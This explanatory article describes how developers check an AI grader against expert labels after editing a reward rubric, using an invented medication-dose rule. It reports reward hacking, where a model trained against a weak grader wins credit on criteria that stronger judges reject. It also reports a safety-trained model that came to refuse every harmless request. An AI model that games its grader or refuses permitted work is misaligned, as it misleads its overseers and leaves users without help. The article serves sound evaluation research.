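# Checking an AI grader against expert labels after its reward rubric is edited

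## What is an AI grader, and what changes when its rubric is edited?

An AI grader is a language model that applies a written list of criteria, called a rubric, to a text and returns a verdict or a score. The text is usually an answer from another language model. Researchers also call the grader a judge, a verifier or an autorater. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing what a model produces. A criterion is one separately judged requirement. Some rubrics produce a single overall mark, or marks on several dimensions. In others, which the survey calls atomic, every criterion is a yes-or-no question. Atomic rubrics are the easiest to check against a person's judgement because each question has only two possible answers.

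Developers first used graders to evaluate finished models, and now they also train models on the verdicts. So whenever someone rewrites a criterion, the developer needs to know whether the grader applies the new wording as intended. The usual check is to collect expert labels, run the grader on the same responses and compare the two. An expert label is the verdict that a qualified person, such as a pharmacist, gives on a response under a stated version of the rubric. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Spotify researchers on content moderation, explains that teams fall back on this comparison because the inner workings of a language model are largely opaque, so nobody can inspect the model to see how it interprets a policy text.

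### From rubric to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, the answer receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm shifts the model towards answers with higher rewards. In mathematics or programming, a script can calculate the reward by checking the result. Developers use a grader for requirements that a script can't check, such as "explains the risks of the treatment clearly".

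Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in this way on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. At each training step, they sampled 16 answers to a question from the model. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, graded each answer by deciding which criteria it met, and the researchers combined those verdicts into a score between 0 and 1. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

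The grader works from a short prompt. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reprints one that tells the grader to be a strict binary judge, evaluate each criterion independently, count a criterion as satisfied only if the response meets all of its requirements, and return true or false for each without explanation. Omitting explanations saves money, but it also leaves no written reasoning that could reveal a misreading. Other graders return more detailed output, such as the one in *MetaRubric* (2026), which gives each criterion separate scores for satisfaction, coverage and support.

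There are two common ways to turn the verdicts into a reward. The first is a weighted sum:

reward = (total weight of the criteria passed) ÷ (total weight of all criteria)

Gunjal and colleagues gave "essential" criteria a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3. "Pitfall" criteria had a weight of 0.9, and an answer passed one by avoiding the error it described.

The other way to combine criteria is to require an answer to meet all of them. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a Meta project on instruction following, set the reward to 1 if the grader judged that an answer met every criterion and to 0 otherwise. After training on that reward, the model satisfied the whole rubric on 58.1% of test prompts, against 53.6% after training on the fraction of criteria met. The test counted only complete successes, which favours the all-or-nothing reward, and fractional credit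 still scored higher in one of the three test categories. *V-Rubrics* (2026) combines the two approaches by giving weighted partial credit but cancelling it if the answer has a confirmed pitfall.

Under an all-must-pass rule, one wrong "fail" reduces the whole reward to zero, and if the grader wrongly fails all 16 answers on the same criterion, the model learns nothing from that question. Under a weighted sum, a wrong verdict changes the reward only by that criterion's share. It is also easier to miss, because different patterns of verdicts can add up to the same reward, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. The total can therefore stay the same after an edit even if individual verdicts change, so the check has to look at verdicts criterion by criterion.

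### Why developers like rules they can edit

In the older approach, human annotators choose the answer they prefer from each pair, a separate reward model learns from these comparisons, and training uses that model's scores. Adding a rule then requires new comparisons. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from OpenAI, where some annotators ranking replies to messages about self-harm favoured those with a US hotline number, which doesn't help people elsewhere. Fixing such a problem often requires relabelling data or collecting new data.

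A second fault was harder to see. The researchers had asked annotators for varied answers to harmless requests without saying how many of the low-ranked answers should be refusals, and too few were. The faulty set made up only about 1% of the reward model's data, but the trained model refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. The researchers discovered this only after the training run.

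OpenAI's alternative was a grader that judges whether short statements, such as "the response contains a short apology", are true of a response, and adds a weighted sum of the results to the reward. OpenAI labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's prompts. When it improved the wording for one statement, the improvement applied at once to all the data. This is OpenAI's account of its own method, and the paper limits the claim to behaviour that can be split into explicit, easily judged rules, unlike the quality of an essay.

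Moderation teams report the same advantage. Palla and colleagues note that platforms revise their guidelines, that relabelling old data to match is often impractical, and that a team with the policy in the prompt can just rewrite the prompt. They also note that a few bad labels average out when a policy is spread over thousands of labelled examples, whereas one badly phrased sentence in a prompt can affect every verdict.

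### An invented example

Suppose that a developer is training a health assistant (this example and the answers below are invented). One criterion in the rubric reads, "The response gives no medication doses." Users complain that the assistant won't give even the doses printed on painkiller packets, so the developer changes the criterion to "The response gives no medication doses except those printed on the label of an over-the-counter product." A user then asks what to take for a headache.

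| Response | Correct verdict, old criterion | Correct verdict, new criterion |
|---|---|---|
| "Take one 200 mg ibuprofen tablet every four to six hours, as the packet directs." | Fail | Pass |
| "Take 800 mg of ibuprofen three times a day." | Fail | Fail |
| "An ordinary painkiller should help. Follow the packet, and ask a pharmacist if you take other medicines." | Pass | Pass |

The 200 mg answer is a changed-verdict case because its correct verdict differs between the old and new wording. The 800 mg answer and the answer without a dose are unchanged-verdict cases. The correct verdict is the one a competent person would reach by applying the sentence, whatever the grader does.

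The 800 mg answer needs the closest check because a grader that applies "over-the-counter" but not "printed on the label" will pass it. Stores sell ibuprofen without a prescription, but 800 mg is a prescription dose that over-the-counter labels don't list.

The edit also changes the reward. Suppose the rubric has three other criteria, two essential and one important, and the 200 mg answer meets all of them. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used, and the dose rule treated as a pitfall, the answer earned 2.7 out of 3.6, or 0.75, under the old wording and earns 1 under the new wording. If the reward requires the answer to pass every criterion, it goes from 0 to 1.

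### Edits that change verdicts and edits that clarify

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company revises its public document on intended model behaviour. Common reasons for an update include ambiguities, where reasonable readers interpret the same text differently, and changes in the underlying policy. A grader's rubric is a different kind of document but is edited for similar reasons, and the grader needs different tests after a clarification than after a policy change.

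The medication edit changes the policy by adding an exception. Other edits of this kind move a threshold or drop a requirement. After such an edit, the grader's verdict should flip in the intended direction on changed-verdict cases and stay the same on all others. Because an exception only loosens a rule, every response that passed the old criterion should pass the new one. If the grader passes a response under the old text and fails it under the new text, at least one of those verdicts is wrong, and the developer can tell this without expert labels.

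A clarifying edit changes a rubric's wording but not its policy. Suppose the policy had always counted "take two tablets" as a dose, and the experts had always failed such answers, but the grader kept passing them because it looked for milligrams. The original criterion is then rewritten as "The response gives no medication doses, whether in milligrams, tablets or spoonfuls." The correct verdicts stay the same, so there are no changed-verdict cases. The grader should still change some of its verdicts, but only ones that were wrong, and the new verdicts should match the expert labels. If the clarification flips verdicts that were already right, it has introduced new errors.

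Rubric authors do not always know which kind of edit they are making. If experts split over "take two tablets" under the original sentence, the longer version settles a question the old text left open, which changes the policy for half of them. It is safer to treat those responses as changed-verdict cases and label them again.

In either case, a changed verdict alone does not show that the repair works. *RubricArmor* (2026) includes this warning in a prompt for a model that reviews revised criteria after a grader has applied both versions to the same answer. In the medication example, the grader might pass the 200 mg answer because it has stopped enforcing the dose rule. Grading the 800 mg answer would reveal this.

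### Why the earlier validation lapses

A grader's rate of agreement with experts describes a particular model applying a particular rubric text, so a rate measured before an edit doesn't describe the edited grader. Mu and colleagues found that both the model and the text matter. On one labelled set, mean accuracy ranged from 43.8% for their smallest grader to 93.6% for their largest, and they often had to revise the prompt for a single statement several times before the grader judged it accurately. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) proposes accepting rubric revisions the way programmers accept code changes, one check at a time and based on evidence.

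How much of the earlier check against expert labels lapses depends on whether the grader sees the criteria separately or together. In *V-Rubrics* the grader receives the answer and one criterion at a time, so an edit to the dose rule leaves the prompts for the other criteria unchanged. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts all the criteria in one prompt. That prompt tells the grader to judge each criterion independently, but the grader may not do so, and the criteria alongside an edited one need at least a quick recheck.

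After the edit, when the grader and an expert disagree, the fault may lie in any of three places:

- The text may not express what its authors wanted. British pharmacies sell tablets of paracetamol with a little codeine over the counter, while American ones require a prescription for them. The new criterion does not say whose rules apply.
- The grader may misread a text that is perfectly clear, as when it passes the 800 mg answer.
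- The expert label may be wrong. A pharmacist who has applied the old rule for months may keep applying it out of habit. Or the label may simply be old: "fail" was right for the 200 mg answer when the expert gave it and is wrong now, although nobody made a mistake.

An expert label made before the rubric edit is particularly harmful because a grader that ignores the edit scores better against it than one that follows the edit. If two pharmacists who have both read the new sentence disagree about the codeine tablets, the problem is more likely the rubric's wording than the grader. If they agree with each other but not with the grader, the grader is probably at fault.

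### Why a misreading costs more in training

Suppose the grader wrongly passes answers like the 800 mg one, and these make up one answer in a hundred. In a one-off evaluation, the pass rate on that criterion comes out one percentage point too high, and the error has no further effect. In training, if another criterion rewards specific advice, an answer with a dose now outscores one without, so the algorithm makes such answers more common.

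Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this growth in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model against a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini. At regular intervals, they took the criteria for which the model had newly begun to receive credit and measured the share of those credits that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. Over the run, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not climb. The panel's verdicts are not expert verdicts, but results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, were consistent with them. The score of the model trained against the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

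Mahmoud and colleagues did not edit any criteria, but the errors they found are directly relevant to the medication edit. In about a third of 53,447 wrongly credited verdicts, the criterion required two things and the grader accepted one. In another 17%, the response made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualifier. The medication edit makes an exception for doses that are both over-the-counter and "printed on the label", and a grader could easily apply it after checking only one of those conditions.

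The effect of a reward can also spread beyond where it began. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins that grew from one model generation to the next. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the cause was a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality that happened to favour creature metaphors. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training carried the habit into other modes. Nobody had edited a rubric in this case, and mentioning goblins is harmless, but a habit of giving wrong doses would not be.

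## How do developers check an edited rubric against expert labels?

Developers should compare the grader with experts before training on the new wording, because training amplifies the grader's errors. *PROBE* (2026), for example, trained a model to find policy breaches by AI agents that use software tools. For four of the policies, a grader judged whether a breach had really happened. Two people labelled 208 of these cases and agreed with each other almost every time, but the grader matched them on only 39.6%. During training, the number of breaches the grader reported under one policy rose from 133 to 302, but a simple programmed check confirmed none of them.

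OpenAI has published several procedures for this comparison, the earliest in 2023. The later ones add safeguards that the first lacked.

### Revising the text until the model agrees with the experts

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a process for refining rules about what people may post online. Policy experts write a policy and label a small set of examples, called the golden set. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its own, look for ambiguous definitions and clarify the policy. GPT-4 then labels the set again, and the process repeats until the experts are satisfied. OpenAI estimated that this cut the time for a policy change from months to hours.

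The experts label once, at the start of the loop, and only the later steps repeat. If a clarification to the text moves the line between allowed and forbidden, some of the original labels become wrong, and the loop has no step for replacing them.

The other weakness is that the experts keep editing against the same small set. They see the model fail on a case and write a sentence that fixes that case, so after several rounds the text may fit the set better than it fits the policy. Even without deliberate fitting, choosing the best of many wordings inflates the score. Suppose experts try ten wordings on 40 cases, and each wording would give the right verdict 85% of the time on a very large sample. The best of the ten will score about 93% on average by luck, but will still be right only about 85% of the time on new cases. This calculation assumes that the wordings make errors independently.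 Real wordings tend to fail on the same hard cases, which narrows the gap.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), describes a similar problem with software that rewrites grading prompts automatically. On four benchmarks with expert grades, a single plain rubric gave the best results, while automatic rewriting often added noise or overfitted the prompt to the synthetic cases used for tuning. Nobody edited by hand in those tests, so they are only indirect evidence about experts and golden sets.

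### From moderation to training rewards

Mu and colleagues applied a similar loop to their rule-based rewards. They started from the policy and had a model generate replies with particular good and bad traits, so that the set would include each kind. They then marked which of the grader's true-or-false statements held for each reply. Of the 518 replies, 268 answered requests that the model should fulfil, 132 answered requests that call for a flat refusal, and 118 answered requests that call for a "soft" refusal, the gentler kind meant for someone who talks about self-harm. To tune the prompt for one statement, they ran the grader on the whole set, read its mistakes, changed the prompt and ran it again.

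The largest grader's accuracy averaged 93.6% but varied widely between criteria. It was 99.6% for spotting threatening language and 82.9% for judging whether a reply gave a complete and accurate answer. A developer who edits one criterion therefore needs the grader's accuracy on that criterion.

The 93.6% probably also overstates the grader's accuracy. Mu and colleagues split the set into 351 training and 167 test replies, but they do not state which replies the accuracy covers. It appears to cover both parts. The largest grader scored 99.14% on the statement about disclaimers, which only the soft-refusal rules use. One error in 116 replies gives that figure, and neither part contained more than 67 soft refusals. If the 93.6% does cover both parts, it includes replies that the researchers had used to tune the prompts.

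They made two further checks that are useful after an edit. Before training, they tested whether the total reward ranked ideal replies above flawed ones. With the largest grader, a flawed reply outranked the ideal one in at most 1.5% of comparisons, against up to 33% with the smallest. This test can reveal an edit that leaves most verdicts right but still gives the wrong answer the higher reward. It is weaker than it looks because the researchers had used the same graders to help select the replies it compared. After training, researchers who knew the policy well rated replies from three models without knowing which model had written each one, a check that doesn't depend on the grader.

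### Keeping a test set apart

By 2025 OpenAI was recommending a stricter division of the expert labels. OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) splits them into three parts:

- About 20% supply example verdicts to include in the grader's prompt.
- About 40% are for tuning. The developer runs the grader, studies where it differs from the expert and rewrites the instructions.
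- About 40% are for testing. The developer runs the finished grader on them once.

The examples have to stay out of the other two parts because a grader that has been given the answer to a case will usually grade that case correctly. The test is limited to one run for the same reason that applied to the ten wordings above. If the developer reads the test disagreements and rewrites the text to fix them, the test cases have become tuning cases, and the next version has to be tested on new cases.

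*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) similarly kept its two sets apart. The researchers were checking a grader that looks for cases where a model sides with a user when it shouldn't. They first compared the grader with human labels on 299 examples, which people had labelled without seeing its verdicts. They then tested the complete grading process on 99 other examples with expert labels.

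### Deciding whether the rubric, the grader or the label is wrong

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's most detailed public procedure. The evaluation measures how well OpenAI's models follow the company's public Model Spec. It has 596 short conversations, each with a short rubric, covering 225 focus areas, each an important clause in the Spec. In one conversation, a developer has set up a bot that may only answer with a single haiku, and a user asks it for three. Under the rubric, only a single haiku complies.

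OpenAI's researchers wrote the conversations and rubrics with help from models such as GPT-5, and at least one researcher reviewed each conversation. To check the rubrics, they wrote hypothetical responses to each conversation, and people labelled each response as compliant or noncompliant. The researchers then scored the same responses using the rubric and compared the scores with the labels. Whenever the two differed, someone reviewed the case to find out whether the rubric, the grader's reading of it or the human label was wrong.

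The people labelled the responses against the Model Spec itself, which makes it possible to catch a bad rubric. If they had labelled against the rubric's wording, they would have repeated any mistake in it, and their labels would have matched the grader's scores. After an edit, experts therefore need to know what the authors wanted as well as the new wording.

The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the Model Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and gives a score from 1 to 7 with its reasons. OpenAI takes five scores for each response and counts the response as compliant only if the median is 6 or 7. For example, scores of 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7 have a median of 6, so the response is compliant.

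Taking the median of five scores makes verdicts steadier. If the grader gives a response a 6 or 7 four times out of five, the response would pass 80% of the time on a single score but about 94% of the time on the median. Fewer verdicts therefore change by chance between the runs before and after an edit. The median does not make verdicts more accurate, though. If the response should fail, it would wrongly pass more often on the median than on a single score.

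Guo and Wolfe do not report how many responses people labelled, how often the grader agreed with them or how the disagreements divided among the three causes, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how well the published method worked. They say the dataset will change as the Model Spec changes, but do not describe how they recheck the grader after a particular edit. The dataset has 596 conversations for 225 focus areas, so an edit to one clause would affect only two or three conversations on average. Guo and Wolfe call the evaluation a "low-resolution view" of how well models follow the Spec.

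They also suggest comparing the grader's verdicts with and without a rubric, but leave this for future work. In theory, the grader needs only the Model Spec, but adding a rubric makes it more accurate. The comparison would help to diagnose an edit by showing where a model already interprets the Spec as intended and where it needs help.

Developers can also look at the direction of the disagreements. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the grader differed from the human majority on 24 of the 299 examples, and in all 24 it marked inappropriate agreement where most people did not. Careless mistakes would probably have gone both ways, so a one-sided pattern suggests that the grader uses a different threshold from the experts. The human labellers also tended to disagree with each other more on those 24, so the definition of inappropriate agreement may need work.

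### What other developers publish

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises developers to compare model graders closely with human experts and to read individual transcripts to see whether the grading was fair. The post gives an example from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. Some of METR's tasks asked the AI to reach a stated score, but the grading required it to exceed that score, so models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored the stated goal. Anthropic considers occasional human review enough once a grading system is robust. Editing the rubric should end this lighter review, but the post gives no procedure for rechecking the grader afterward.

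The same question applies to *Claude's constitution*, in which Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training and promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from it. According to *Constitutional Adherence*, an outside summary, Anthropic tests Claude's adherence with a model that creates scenarios covering 40 areas of the constitution, and each transcript is scored from −3 to +3. These scores measure how well Claude follows the constitution, but checking whether the scorer applies a revised passage correctly would require separately comparing its scores with people's.

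In *Build an expert judge*, a more practical guide on Google's Chrome for Developers site, experts write the rubric, label 30 to 50 samples and give a reason for each label. They revise the rubric until they agree. The developer then tunes the grader and tests it on 15 to 20 new samples. The guide tells developers to repeat the alignment when the underlying model changes or the product changes fundamentally, but it does not mention later edits to the rubric.

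The guide suggests saving time by having a model draft the labels and reasons for the experts to correct. This is risky after an edit, because an expert who starts from a model's verdict may accept the misreading that the check is meant to find. A safer suggestion in the guide is for a lone expert to relabel a random 10% of the samples a week later without seeing the earlier answers. If the two sets of labels differ, the rubric is not yet stable.

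*Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide based on work with more than 30 companies, includes a flow chart in which the developer responds to any material change by going back to building a dataset for the expert to review, and only then tests the grader. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind or Meta has published a comparable procedure.

### The procedure applied to the medication rule

Together, these sources suggest a procedure for checking the previous section's medication rule, which now allows doses "printed on the label of an over-the-counter product". The cases and numbers below are invented.

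First, two pharmacists read the rubric's new sentence and a short note about what the developer wants from it. Each then labels the same 200 answers separately, without seeing the old labels or the grader's verdicts, and writes a reason for each label. They discuss their disagreements only after both have finished. The developer then randomly picks 100 answers for tuning and sets the other 100 aside for the test. A later section covers how to choose the 200 answers.

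Next, the developer runs the grader twice on the tuning answers, once with the old sentence and once with the new one, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Without the old run, the developer couldn't tell whether the edit had caused a wrong verdict. Four of the answers might come out like this:

| Answer recommends | Pharmacists, new text | Grader, old text | Grader, new text | Likely cause |
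|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mg of ibuprofen, as on the packet | Pass | Fail | Pass | None: the edit worked |
| 800 mg of ibuprofen | Fail | Fail | Pass | Grader ignored "printed on the label" |
| Two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, as on the packet | Fail | Fail | Pass | Wrong label: both pharmacists applied the old rule |
| Paracetamol with codeine, as on a British packet | Split | Fail | Pass | Text doesn't say which country's rules apply |

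Each cause needs a different fix. For the paracetamol answer, the pharmacists correct their labels and the developer leaves the rubric unchanged. For the codeine answer, the developer decides which country's rules apply and rewrites the sentence, and the pharmacists then relabel every answer the decision affects.

The 800 mg answer is harder to fix because the sentence is already clear. The developer could include a similar answer in the prompt as an example of a fail, or split the rule into separate questions about whether shops sell the product without a prescription and whether the dose is on the label. The evidence on splitting is mixed. Anthropic recommends a separate grader for each dimension of a task, and Mu and colleagues found that models judge specific questions more accurately than broad ones. But Dev and colleagues found that breaking a rubric into smaller criteria consistently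 gave worse results than simpler methods. The developer would have to try both the single rule and the split version on the tuning answers.

Every repair is a new edit, so the grader has to judge all 100 tuning answers again. Once the developer has settled on a wording, the grader judges the 100 test answers for the first and only time. If it matches the pharmacists on 97 of the tuning answers and 91 of the test answers, the developer reports 91%. If that is too low, the developer can study the nine errors and revise the sentence again, but the next version will need a new test set.

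Developers can reuse old test answers to check that the rubric's next edit hasn't made grading worse, as long as the answers' labels still match the rubric's current text. Anthropic's approach to testing AI agents is similar. Tasks that an agent has learned to do reliably move into a regression suite, which developers run continually to check that nothing has got worse.

### What to record

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends keeping a golden set under version control alongside the prompts it tests. The set should have 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run after every change. Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that write software, ties each verdict to the version of the work under review, the version of the checker and the environment in which it ran.

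For an edited rubric, the developer needs to record at least three versions with every result:

- **Grader version:** the exact model, the full prompt with any examples, and settings such as the number of scores per response and the passing mark.
- **Rubric version:** the exact text of each criterion and the date it took effect.
- **Label version:** who labelled the response, when, which rubric text they had read and their reasons.

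It also helps to record whether each response belongs to the tuning set or the test set, and whether anyone has used it to revise the rubric.

Without these records, a change in scores is hard to interpret. In the Model Spec evaluation, GPT-4o complied on 72% of the conversations and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe expected some of that improvement because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. OpenAI describes the effect as small, but readers can only judge this claim if they know which version of the Spec each model was trained on and which the grader applied.

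Recording the rubric version with each label also solves the problem of outdated labels. The sample entry in Google's guide contains the response, the expert's verdict and the expert's reason. If it also included the version of the criterion that the expert read, a script could find every label that predates the new medication rule, and the old "fail" for the 200 mg answer would go back to the pharmacists.

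## What does agreement with experts show?

In the medication example, the finished grader matched the pharmacists on 91 of 100 test answers. That could be a poor result if nearly all the answers deserve a pass, or an excellent one if the two pharmacists would match each other on only 85.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of responses on which the grader and the expert give the same verdict. It misleads when one verdict is much more common than the other. If experts pass 90 of 100 responses, a grader that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time but misses all 10 failures.

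Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each kept the same pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. Here the experts pass 90% and the grader passes 100%, so both would pass a response 0.9 × 1 = 90% of the time, and both would fail one 0.1 × 0 = 0% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 90%, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

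Sensitivity is the share of truly passing responses that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of truly failing responses that it fails. A grader that passes everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

Many papers report macro F1 instead. For the verdict "pass", F1 is twice the number of responses that both the expert and the grader passed, divided by the number the expert passed plus the number the grader passed. F1 for "fail" works the same way, and macro F1 is the average of the two, so the rare verdict counts as much as the common one.

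A second invented grader shows how much raw agreement can leave out. It passes 82 of the 90 good responses and fails 8 of the 10 bad ones.

| Measure | Grader that passes everything | Second grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.56 |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 91% |
| Specificity | 0% | 80% |

In training, the model could learn something from the second grader's verdicts but nothing from the first's, though the second grader would also penalize 8 good answers.

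Raw agreement and kappa can change after a rubric edit even if the grader's error rates stay the same, because the edit can change how many responses deserve a pass. Suppose a grader passes 90% of the responses it should pass and fails 80% of those it should fail, under both wordings. If half of the responses deserved a pass under the old criterion and 90% do under the new one, raw agreement rises from 85% to 89% while kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.53.

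Sensitivity and specificity are better for this comparison because they don't depend on the pass rate, but they do depend on how hard the cases are. Under "no medication doses", a grader could fail an answer as soon as it found a dose. Under the new rule, it has to tell a packet dose from a prescription dose, so the remaining failures are harder to spot. Specificity may drop after such an edit because the task is harder, even if the wording doesn't confuse the grader.

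### How high can agreement go?

A grader can't agree perfectly with experts who disagree with one another. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 medical benchmark, gives a sense of this limit because its developers compared their grader with physicians on a large scale. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that the comparison covers 34 criteria and 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 cases. In each case, physicians judge whether a response to a conversation meets one criterion. In 94% of cases, exactly two physicians gave a verdict.

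GPT-4.1, the grader, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' labels. Physicians passed 77% of cases, so a grader that passed everything would have scored about 0.44. Macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the medical theme, which puts the grader near the top of that range. HealthBench concludes that the grader agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, with both rates between 55% and 75%.

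Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, which implies 77.5% agreement. That is above the published range, so the 22.5% and the range must have been calculated differently. If chance alone would produce about 65% agreement at this pass rate, 77.5% agreement corresponds to a kappa of a little under 0.4.

The split cases also cap the grader's score, because when two physicians give opposite verdicts, the grader can match only one of them. Even a grader that was right on every unanimous case would agree with a randomly chosen physician only about 89% of the time, so no grader could reach a 95% target on a criterion with this many split cases.

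Borgohain and Mariathas then looked at why physicians disagreed, and their results suggest that rewording criteria would do little to reduce disagreement. The criterion being applied explained 15.8% of the variation in verdicts, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Criteria that called for a value judgement produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones, but the language of the criteria explained only about 1% of the disagreement. Differences in how strict physicians were explained just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

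They attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variation in verdicts to the individual case and treat it as noise in judgement, but it also includes ordinary differences in quality between responses. Their statistical model has terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the response, so when one answer meets a criterion and another doesn't, that difference counts towards the 81.8% even if both physicians agree on each answer.

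The clearest finding is that physicians disagreed more often when a conversation was missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted HealthBench's conversations by whether they contained uncertainty, and of what kind. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out context or used ambiguous phrasing, compared with 13.4% of cases where medicine has no settled answer and 13.2% of cases without uncertainty. Even so, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

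The codeine answer has this problem because the verdict depends on the country, which the user never mentioned. A rubric author can't supply the missing fact but can tell the grader and the pharmacists what to assume. Beyond that, a split between two experts is weaker evidence of a badly worded criterion than it first appears. The comparison may understate the role of wording, though, because it covers only HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria. The name suggests that physicians had already vetted those criteria, whereas a newly rewritten criterion has had no such vetting.

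Experts don't always agree with themselves either. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists reread breast biopsies they had diagnosed before. For atypia, a borderline diagnosis, they reached the same conclusion only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how many of the 22.5% are lapses the physician would reverse on a second look.

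Uncertain labels also weaken comparisons between graders. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares many grader designs on ratings of toxicity and sentiment. The researchers acknowledge that their human ratings contain measurement error and that some of their reference labels come partly from agreement among graders, which weakens any claim about accuracy.

For an edited criterion, the useful benchmark is how often two experts agree when both apply the new text to the same responses. The developer should also report the grader's agreement separately for cases where the experts were unanimous. If agreement is 98% on those cases and 50% on cases where the experts split, their labels can do little more to improve the grader. If it is 85% on the unanimous cases, the grader is making mistakes that the experts can confidently identify.

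### When a criterion has two reasonable readings

Developers usually combine several expert verdicts into one "correct" label by majority vote. Guerdan and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that this can make a worse grader look better. They focus on rating indeterminacy, where a single rater, on reflection, would accept more than one verdict on the same response. If the form allows only one answer, the rater picks one and the other isn't recorded.

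Suppose 100 answers include 20 on which the medication rule supports either verdict. The pharmacists must choose one verdict for each, and they fail all 20 out of caution. Grader A also fails all 20 but makes 8 errors on the 80 clear answers. Grader B passes all 20 and makes 2 errors on the clear ones. Measured against the pharmacists' labels, A scores 92% and B scores 78%. If either verdict counts as correct on those 20, A still scores 92% but B scores 98%. Allowing only one correct label ranks the graders in the wrong order, because A gets credit for sharing the pharmacists' caution.

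Guerdan and colleagues prove that the lost information can't be recovered from the single choices alone. Unless the form offers an option for every situation, infinitely many patterns of verdicts an expert would accept fit the same forced answers.

They then tested how much this matters on 11 existing rating tasks, such as judging whether a summary is fluent or factually consistent, with nine commercial models. They asked each model to grade the same items twice, once by choosing a single rating and once by marking every reasonable rating. Models that gave similar single ratings differed widely in which other ratings they marked as reasonable. For summary fluency, the probability that a model that had answered "not fluent" also marked "fluent" as reasonable ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

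Next they used the agreement scores to pick the best grader for a practical task, either filtering content or estimating how common a property is. Graders picked by agreement with single ratings did up to 31% worse at the task than those picked by the proposed method.

The human judgments in this experiment were partly simulated. The datasets recorded only the single answer each person chose, so the researchers had to assume how often people would also have accepted the other answer, and they repeated the analysis over a range of assumptions. The damage grew with the amount of indeterminacy they assumed, and when they assumed little, the best of the standard measures did almost as well as their own. The 31% is therefore an estimate of what can go wrong, and the risk is smaller for a developer whose criteria leave few cases open.

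They recommend closing the gap in the task where possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option for cases where both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Otherwise, raters should mark every verdict they find acceptable, and the developer should compare these sets of verdicts with the grader's. That takes more effort per response, but in their tests, collecting both a single verdict and a full set for only 100 items, then using them to correct the rest, was nearly as effective.

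An edit can make a clear criterion ambiguous. Under "The response gives no medication doses," the codeine answer fails in every country. With the exception for over-the-counter products, the verdict depends on the country, because only some countries sell codeine over the counter. Agreement between the grader and the pharmacists could then fall even if the grader follows the new sentence as carefully as it followed the old one. A clarification, such as the one about tablets and spoonfuls, should bring the experts' verdicts closer together, and it may show that some of the grader's old "errors" were defensible readings of vague wording.

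*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms, which have several separate meanings, from vague terms, which have one meaning with unclear boundaries. This distinction helps to predict which rubric edits will work. "Over-the-counter" is ambiguous because its meaning differs between countries, and naming the country fixes it. "Explains the risks clearly" is vague, and no rewording will make its boundary sharp, though examples of passes and fails can narrow the range of doubtful cases.

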